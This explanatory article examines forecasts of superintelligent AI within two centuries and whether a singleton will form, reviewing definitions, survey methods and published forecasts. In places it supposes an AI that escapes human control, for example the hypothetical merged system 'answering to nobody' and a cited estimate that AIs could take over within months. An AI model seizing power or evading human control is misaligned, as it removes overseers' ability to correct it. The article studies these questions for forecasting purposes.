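# Forecasting superintelligent AI within two centuries and its chance of becoming a singleton

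## What superintelligence and a singleton are, and how to word the question

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A singleton is a hypothetical world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using both terms by the late 1990s. Researchers, forecasting platforms and bloggers have since estimated how likely it is that superintelligence will arrive within some period, and that one AI system, or one authority backed by AI, will then control the world.

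Superintelligence and a singleton are separate claims, though people often confuse them. Superintelligence concerns what machines can do, while a singleton exists when one agency holds power at the top. That agency need not involve AI and could be an all-human world government. Superintelligence also need not produce a singleton. A world with a dozen superintelligences, each controlled by a different country and none able to dominate the rest, would not contain one. Forecasters call an outcome with several such powers multipolar and an outcome with a single one unipolar.

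These probabilities are degrees of belief, since nobody can repeat the next two centuries and count how often a singleton forms. A forecaster who says 70% thinks the claim is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn where 70 of the 100 balls are red, and should be willing to bet accordingly. Each probability applies to a claim as it is worded. In *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a list of personal probabilities, the social scientist Jacy Anthis (2021) gives the chance that each statement is true as Anthis defines it, and says that anyone who disputes a number by defining the terms differently is only arguing about words. Definitions matter more than usual here because "superintelligence" and "singleton" both cover a very wide range of possible worlds.

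### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which people and which tasks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already beat humans in many respects without being general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things. Anthis requires a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, including physical movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

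Small differences in wording can shift forecast dates by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used two phrasings. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, the median forecast (the date as likely to be too early as too late) was 2047. For "full automation of labor", it was 2116, which is 69 years later, although many readers would think the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

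Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, and left open how anyone might build it. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually every task. As an illustration, they picture tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably do better than that, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because better tools make humans more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the bar. In the extreme case, humans could match superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the problem.

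Alexander separates two milestones that other writers would both call superintelligence. The first is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and the second is AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled labs and factories. He gives even odds that the first arrives within four years of AGI, and even odds that the second arrives within ten. He is 75% confident that the first will arrive within ten years of AGI, but allows fifty years for the second at the same confidence. The choice of milestone therefore moves his 75% forecast by forty years.

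Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his three speeds: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. A slow takeoff can delay superintelligence past a question's deadline even if AGI arrives well before it. If AGI came in 2100 and takeoff lasted 150 years, superintelligence would arrive in 2250, too late for a deadline of 2226.

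A question about "one" superintelligence also needs a rule for counting superintelligences. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, much as today's language models do. Alexander's genius-level milestone allows one AI for physics and a separate one for music, so AI could reach it even if no single system did. The count would differ depending on whether systems are grouped by owner, goals or training.

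### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

In a November 1998 e-mail, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he did not yet have a definition of a singleton that satisfied him, but he offered some pointers. A singleton need not have a unified mind; it could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The idea had more to do with global efficiency. A Darwinian race to colonise space, of the kind the economist Robin Hanson had described, would waste too much to be compatible with a singleton. Bostrom's concept did not specify what goal the efficiency should serve.

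Later writers use the definition from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), in which he wrote up some informal remarks he had published in 2002. A journal published the note in 2006. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

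Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, if it went on to dominate the world. Other examples have no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept basically the same values, Bostrom would count the values together with everyone who holds them as one agency. A moral code could also be a singleton if everyone followed it and it prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. Such a code might spread to everyone if it told followers to give one another preferential treatment, because holdouts would gain by joining once enough people followed it and could check on one another.

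A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its goals. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be nearly undetectable in daily life. According to Bostrom, the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The wiki of the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a looser definition that requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

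A government of all the Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe, though, if they were too far apart to affect one another. The condition about colonies could matter over two centuries, because on a strict reading a self-governing settlement on Mars would prevent a world government on Earth from being a singleton.

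Such a broad definition suits a philosopher comparing long-run futures but is awkward for a forecaster. It depends on what an agency is able to do, and a judge can more easily confirm that an agency has defeated one challenger than that it would defeat any challenger. A singleton based on converging values is even harder to judge, because someone has to decide how alike the values must be. And because a world republic or a moral code can also count as a singleton, a high probability for "some singleton" is a much weaker claim than the same probability for "an AI takes over the world".

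### The choices that make it a question

The question should first specify a capability threshold, since the definitions above show how much the answer depends on it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters need to say which stage they mean: the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company; its deployment in widely used products; or the point at which it measurably changes economies and states. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A lag of some decades between stages will often make no difference to a question with a 200-year deadline, but it can determine the answer to one with a five-year window.

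The threshold for power varies even more. Bostrom requires supremacy over everyone. Anthis's weaker test is that there be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes "more powerful than any single government". A machine could pass that test and still lose to an alliance of governments, so it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The play-money prediction site Manifold has a market on this claim, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. The market's headline uses the word "singleton", but the full question uses the weaker test. Anthis explained in the comments that the answer is no if a second superintelligence appears before the first has become more powerful than any single government, whatever happens afterwards.

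Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on a large forecasting platform, measures power by economic weight. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes its criterion as requiring that, within five years of the first transformative AI, more than half of world economic output be attributable to the single most powerful AI system. The question defines transformative AI as AI that brings economic growth to 20–30% a year. Statisticians could try to estimate an AI's share of output, but that share is only a proxy for who rules. One AI model could do most of the world's work and still be subject to laws passed by ordinary parliaments. An AI that commanded the only effective army could hold supreme power while producing very little. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, also differs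 from actual rule, because whoever holds one might decline to use it.

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be an AI, a state, a company or a small group. Readers could therefore interpret the same 40% forecast differently depending on what worries them: one as the chance that machines escape human control, another as the chance that a dictator rules with obedient machines. If a company's board runs a superintelligence, a workable test of which one rules is whether the board could overrule the AI or the AI could overrule the board.

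The question also needs a specific minimum duration, or a coup that holds for a week might count. Bostrom thought a singleton might be permanently stable once formed, but he did not include permanence in the definition.

His own hypothesis, which has no deadline, is that Earth-originating intelligent life will *eventually* form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, partly because human societies have kept joining into larger units. While intelligent life survives, an "eventually" claim can be confirmed but not refuted, so nobody can score it. Claims with the deadlines "by 2226" and "within ten years of the first superintelligence" can both be scored, and they can easily have very different probabilities. The Metaculus question closes to forecasts in 2035 and is scheduled to resolve in 2050. If transformative AI first appeared in 2048, the five-year window would end after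 the scheduled resolution.

A forecast's conditions are easy to overlook because authors tend to put them in footnotes. Anthis attaches "no AGI or population collapse" to many forecasts on other subjects, where collapse means a fall to below roughly a billion people. Alexander's dates assume no catastrophe like a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Yet in the same essay he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI reaches the point where humans could no longer stop it. His AGI dates therefore leave out a large share of the futures he expects, and a reader who wants an unconditional date has to account for them. Conditions can also be useful. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts conditional on policy, since a government can't learn from a bare 20% whether its own actions would change the figure.

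Someone has to decide how the question resolves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scale that runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", and finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Revision and certification both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. A question meant to last two centuries will outlive its author, so leaving such decisions to the author's discretion is a real problem. Pfau guesses that a third of AI questions on Metaculus, and two thirds on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten percentage points. This is one user's impression and not a count, but most of those questions concern far more tangible things than world supremacy. One remedy, used by many entries in *long list of ai questions*, is a "resolution council", a panel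 willing to make a subjective judgment when no measurement will do.

### Three different probabilities

Even with every term fixed, a figure can answer any of three questions:

- P(superintelligence by 2226): the chance that the technology arrives in time, whoever ends up in charge.
- P(singleton given superintelligence): the chance of a single supreme agency in those futures where superintelligence does arrive.
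- P(both by 2226): the chance that both exist by the deadline.

They fit together by the ordinary rule for joint probabilities:

P(both by 2226) = P(superintelligence by 2226) × P(singleton by 2226, given superintelligence by 2226)

If a forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of becoming a singleton if it arrives, the chance of both is 40%. A reader who took the 50% as the chance of both would overestimate it by ten points. The error is larger when arrival is less likely. If the chance of arrival were 20%, the chance of both would be 10%, and the reader would overestimate it by 40 points.

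The conditional probability needs a date, because if superintelligence arrives in 2220, a singleton has only six years to form before the deadline. A forecaster's undated figure for a singleton "given superintelligence" may therefore be well above the dated one that the formula uses. The formula also doesn't require superintelligence to cause the singleton. If humans formed a world republic in 2100 and built superintelligence under it in 2150, both would exist by 2226, though superintelligence would have played no part in the republic's rise. A forecaster who means that superintelligence *leads to* a singleton has to include that in the question. The overall chance of a singleton by 2226 is at least as large as the joint figure, because it also includes singletons that form without superintelligence.

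### One future, several answers

Suppose three companies in different countries each switch on a superintelligence in 2060, a few weeks apart, and world growth passes 20% that year for the first time. By 2065 each system is stronger than any government and accounts for a little under a third of world output. They compete peacefully for three decades. In 2090 they merge into one system that answers to nobody and can stop any rival within reach, and it is still in place in 2226.

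| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does superintelligence exist by 2226? | Yes | Three systems qualify from 2060 |
| Does a singleton eventually form (Bostrom)? | Yes | The merged system qualifies from 2090 |
| Do both exist by 2226? | Yes | 2090 is before the deadline |
| Does a singleton form within ten years of the first superintelligence? | No | Three rivals share the top until 2090 |
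| Does the first superintelligence outgrow every government before a second exists (Anthis)? | No | The second came weeks later |
| Does one system account for over half of world output within five years of transformative AI (Metaculus, as Pfau quotes it)? | No | The largest share in 2065 is under a third |
| Does a state, company or small group of people rule alone? | No | The merged system answers to nobody |
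| Does a singleton form by 2226 and last 150 years? | Open until 2240 | The merged system would be only 136 years old in 2226 |

If two forecasters both foresaw this scenario perfectly but defined "singleton" differently, one could put the chance of a singleton at 100% and the other at 0%.

Small changes to the story would change some of the answers. If the three systems signed a self-enforcing treaty in 2090 and stayed separate, the answer could still be yes under Bostrom's definition, but it would be no if the question asked about "one AI system". An independent Mars colony would change the answer under the strict reading of Bostrom's definition to no. If governments had paused AI research for five years in the 2040s, any forecast conditional on "no pause" would be void, neither right nor wrong.

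### A checklist for a well-formed question

- Capability: what must the AI do better than whom, and does a laboratory demonstration count?
- Counting: when do many copies, or several cooperating systems, make one?
- Power: supremacy over everyone, more strength than any one government, or a share of output?
- Ruler: an AI, a state, a company, a small group, or any of them?
- Reach: Earth only, or every settlement within range?
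- Duration: how many years must the arrangement hold?
- Deadline: a calendar date, or a period that starts with some other event?
- Conditions: does a collapse or a deliberate slowdown void the question, or count as a no?
- Quantity: arrival, a singleton given arrival, or both by the date?
- Judge: who decides unclear cases, and who may change the test?

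## Reading existing forecasts of when superintelligence arrives

Many forecasts cited for superintelligence are about something weaker, usually a machine that can do most human jobs. Forecasts of superintelligence itself tend to give the time it would take to appear once human-level AI exists. To get a date, a reader has to add that time to a forecast for human-level AI, after checking that both define human-level AI the same way. The forecasts also depend on who answered and how the question was worded.

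### An early survey and its sample

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. To avoid loaded terms, the survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

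Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within a given time after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment (2017)* criticizes the sample because only 29 of the 170 answers came from the list of most-cited authors, while 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants had chosen to work on general intelligence and were also the most likely to reply. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by only ten years between the two groups, at 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. They differed much more on superintelligence, with the AGI group giving a 90% chance that it would follow within thirty years and the most-cited authors giving 50%. The overall figure of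 75% therefore depends heavily on who replied.

Respondents could also tick "never" for any of the dates, which meant that their confidence in HLMI would never reach that level, not that HLMI would never come. Twenty-eight people (16.5%) ticked it for the 90% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date, and two (1.2%) for the 10% date. Only those last two thought HLMI very unlikely ever to exist. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the published 90% date is earlier than it would be if they had counted those 28 people as later than everyone else.

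Even without them, the mean and median differ a lot. The mean 90% date was 2183, more than a century after the median of 2075, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull the mean upwards. This gap matters for a forecast of the next two centuries, because the median respondent was 90% confident of HLMI by 2075 while a minority thought it might take many centuries.

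An older poll found far more doubt. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom, who published these results, asked different people a different question in their own survey. The 2006 question sounds like it is about minds, and someone could answer "never" while still expecting machines to do most jobs.

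The 2012–13 answers imply a rough probability of superintelligence. A 90% chance of HLMI by 2075, times a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years, gives about 68% by 2105. The most-cited authors' answers (90% by 2070, then 50%) give 45% by 2100. Both results are approximate because they multiply medians from separate questions, and they leave out any superintelligence that arrives more than thirty years after HLMI. The survey had no question about longer gaps, so it can't be used to calculate a probability for 2226.

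### Every task or every occupation

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question was about feasibility, so the machines would not need to be in use.

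This survey is the source of the 69-year gap between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, since occupations are made up of tasks. The gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* reports the 2016 wave of the survey, in which 352 researchers gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years.

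Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a specific hard case may well make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have thought that "occupation" included physical work but "task" did not, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

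Respondents seem to pay much less attention to other parts of a definition. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, which reports a 2019 survey, used a weaker definition for most of its HLMI forecasts, requiring machines to collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, which required machines to beat human workers at every task. Dropping the hardest tenth of tasks should bring the date forward by much more than a year, so respondents were probably answering a vaguer question about when AI gets very good.

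The 2023 survey also covered superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. The 10% figure matches the one from 2012–13, although the 2023 survey counted from a much more demanding level of AI.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was to happen by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If people held firm beliefs, both methods would give the same curve. For HLMI, those who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier surveys had shown the same pattern. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the published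 date of 2047 combines both sets of answers with equal weight.

The team got the 2047 figure by fitting a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and averaging the curves, so it isn't the median of individual answers. The curves come from the gamma family, which always climbs to 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. Figures far in the future also come partly from the shape of the curve. Someone who was asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead gave no probability for any year after 2073, four decades before the 2116 date for full automation.

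These details matter for a two-century forecast. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Those two points almost exactly fit a constant chance of about 0.75% a year, which would give a 54% chance by 2126 and 78% by 2226. For HLMI, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those points fit a constant chance of about 3% a year, which would give 95% by 2126 and more than 99% by 2226.

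| Wording | By 2126 | By 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 95% | over 99% |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 54% | 78% |

The real averages probably rise more slowly at the far end, since 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that some respondents put human-level AI hundreds of years away. Even so, someone who cites the survey for the next hundred years can get either near-certainty or about a 50% chance, depending on the question, and neither number is about superintelligence.

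The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results even more than the wording of its questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Another skewed sample comes from an annual forecasting survey popular with people worried about AI safety. Its respondents gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040, and reports that 90% of them did. That 90% is the share of respondents who expected HLMI by 2040, not the probability the group gave it, since a respondent who thought it only 55% likely may be included.

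### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a slower exercise than a survey, in which 169 people spent four months making forecasts, arguing in teams and revising. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts, only some of whom specialised in AI. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and well-argued reasons. For long-range questions, whose answers nobody could check in time, they used reciprocal scoring.

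*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the institute, reports the results. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Another was when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046. Only about thirty superforecasters and a dozen experts, five of them AI specialists, answered the Bostrom question.

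A follow-up questionnaire with a direct question about AGI produced much lower forecasts. Seventy-eight superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as deeply. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 figures on the Bostrom question gives 42% for 2070. The two groups only partly overlapped and the thresholds differ, but it is hard to explain a threefold drop by those differences alone. The follow-up also offered no rewards and involved no discussion.

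Some answers contradicted each other. Experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. It seems that even skilled forecasters had no settled estimate for AGI and came up with one when asked.

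XPT participants listed wars, deliberate slowdowns and catastrophes among their reasons for expecting later dates, so their forecasts allow for futures in which something stops AI research. This is an advantage for a reader who wants an unconditional probability. Respondents to the HLMI questions in the large surveys were told to ignore major disruption. An XPT figure can therefore be lower than a survey figure even when the participant and the respondent agree about the technology.

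### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same broad panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*. In Wave 8, held in April and May 2026, panelists were asked when AGI would arrive. The next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and other harms.

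Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a fairly strict definition in Wave 8. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

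The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of futures in which most of the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the date by which experts think AGI has an even chance. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which passes 50% in the late 2050s. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and the odd case where AGI exists but most of the panel disagrees.

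LEAP has no direct forecast for superintelligence. Its closest forecast uses a ten-level scale of technological importance, whose top level, a "technology of the epoch", is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. AI might reach that level through superintelligence, but it might also do so if very large numbers of human-level machines transformed the world.

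### When a share of votes becomes a probability

In LEAP's first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. A critic objected in an EA Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the experts had predicted vote shares rather than given probabilities.

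Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Her expected vote share for "rapid" is 23%, the same as her probability that it wins the vote. A second expert is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. He also answers 23%, though he thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote. Readers of the published average can't tell which of these views the experts hold.

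One of the report's authors defended letting the panel's later judgment settle the question, because this makes it possible to reward accuracy on something no measurement could settle. The author argued that the result could still express the probability that reality best matches a scenario, but agreed that the missing words "best matching" should be added. In December 2025 the institute went further and changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic was right about the arithmetic, and the revised wording is the one to quote.

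The critic also objected to the choices offered. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no option describing that view, and the critic worried that these choices would raise everyone's idea of normal progress. The author replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can measure the effect without running a second version of the question. Presentation in general is a reasonable concern, though. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

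Wave 8's AGI question avoids the first problem because respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Their answers are still forecasts of what other people will say.

### Metaculus and the gap after weak AGI

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and publishes a combined forecast that changes as people update theirs. On its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the combined forecast was February 2033 in June 2026, November 2030 in October, and 15 April 2030 in early December, when it included about 1,900 forecasters. October's range of March 2028 to October 2036 covered the middle half of the probability, so forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would come after October 2036.

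According to the copy of the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio to count. It must also answer questions well across many fields, solve hard programming problems and, with a robot body, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system could meet all these criteria and still be unable to do many jobs, while one that fails to assemble the car could still automate most office work.

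On the same site, casens (2021) asks, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow a "weakly general" system. The threshold for weakly general is low and includes a simpler Turing test and a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leaving exam. Here, an AI is superintelligent if it can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, or can learn to within a week. It may build specialised machines to do so, such as robots that beat professional footballers. This standard is lower than Bostrom's in one way, since equalling the best humans is enough, but it covers physical skills that many definitions leave out.

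In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the gap at 28.1 months, with a middle range of 8.45 to 117 months. They expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding the two medians gives January 2030, ten months before their October date for the first general AI. It would be strange for a machine that can equal the best humans at everything to arrive before one that can build a model car. Part of the explanation is that both forecasts have long tails on the late side, so combining them properly would give a later date than adding their medians. The two questions were also answered by different people, with about 1,800 forecasting weak AGI and 357 forecasting the gap. Still, the 28.1 months are counted from weak AGI, a very modest milestone, so adding them to the date for general AI would be wrong.

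For a two-century horizon, the tails of these forecasts are more useful than their medians. In a February 2025 snapshot, the Metaculus community gave a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. In July 2025, it gave a 12.1% chance that the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would exceed fifty years. Together, these suggest at least an 85% chance of superintelligence by 2226, assuming that nearly all the probability of general AI arriving by 2199 falls early enough to leave room for a fifty-year gap. But forecasters have little reason to estimate the tails carefully, since none of them will be around to collect points in 2200 and a small change to a tail doesn't lower their scores.

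### Forecasts by individuals

In June 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the chance of AGI, which he defines in terms of knowledge work, was 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that AI is already clever enough in a narrow sense, and that the other abilities it needs, such as working on long tasks, are improving steadily. The remaining 25%, for after 2045, is partly a general allowance for being wrong about everything.

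Alexander also describes the scenario he considers most likely, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and AI that can advance technology by a century in a year arrives in the late 2030s. His median for AGI is later, at 2034, and adding his median gap of ten years gives 2044 for the more advanced AI. The most likely scenario tends to come earlier than the median when delays can be much longer than speedups, so readers who mistake this scenario for his forecast will think he is more confident of an early date than he is.

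Two founders of Google DeepMind gave shorter dates in the autumn, though for AGI rather than superintelligence. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in *'It's Soon'*. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg may not be the more optimistic, since "minimal" suggests an easier threshold.

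Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, does use that word, but for two different machines, one that can fully automate AI research and one that can do every digital task. The blogger thinks the first is somewhat less than 50% likely to exist in 2027, a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose November update he was discussing. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's figure is for loss of human control, which Mowshowitz lists separately from any capability milestone.

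The sceptics' timelines are harder to pin down. Alexander says the team behind *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect AI to spread slowly as earlier technologies did, seem to think AGI after 2045 is possible. He calls the research group Epoch the smartest people he knows with late timelines. He first wrote that their view rested mostly on AI spreading slowly through the economy, then added that someone from Epoch had told him this was untrue, so second-hand accounts of sceptics' reasons need checking. The page for casens's question lists an October 2025 Business Insider headline in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says AI agents will take a decade to work properly. That remark is more than a year old and concerns agents, so it should not be treated as a current forecast of AGI. The XPT superforecasters gave the lowest numerical forecasts, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress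 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

These people's forecasts are not all independent. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's dates, and Metaculus users cite the project's November update as a factor in their own forecast. If the project has made a mistake, it will carry over into several of the numbers below.

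### The forecasts side by side

Five entries in the table concern superintelligence. Only Patel's gives a calendar date. The other four give only the time from an earlier milestone to superintelligence, and the milestones differ.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Number | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | AGI |
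| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years of the event above, 75% within 30 | Superintelligence |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | AGI |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | AGI |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI is vastly better than humans | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 | Superintelligence |
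| Hadshar (XPT) | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | By 2100: superforecasters 74.8%, experts 85% | AGI |
| Hadshar (XPT) | 2022 | "Advanced AI" passes four tests | Median: superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 | Weaker than most AGI |
| Hadshar (follow-up) | 2022–23 | Cheap AI fully substitutes for human labour, or has as large an effect | By 2070: superforecasters 13%, experts 25% | AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; experts' median 2050 if so | AGI |
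| Metaculus | December 2026 | First general AI | April 2030 | AGI |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | AI equals the best humans at any task | 28.1 months after weak AGI | Superintelligence, by a low bar |
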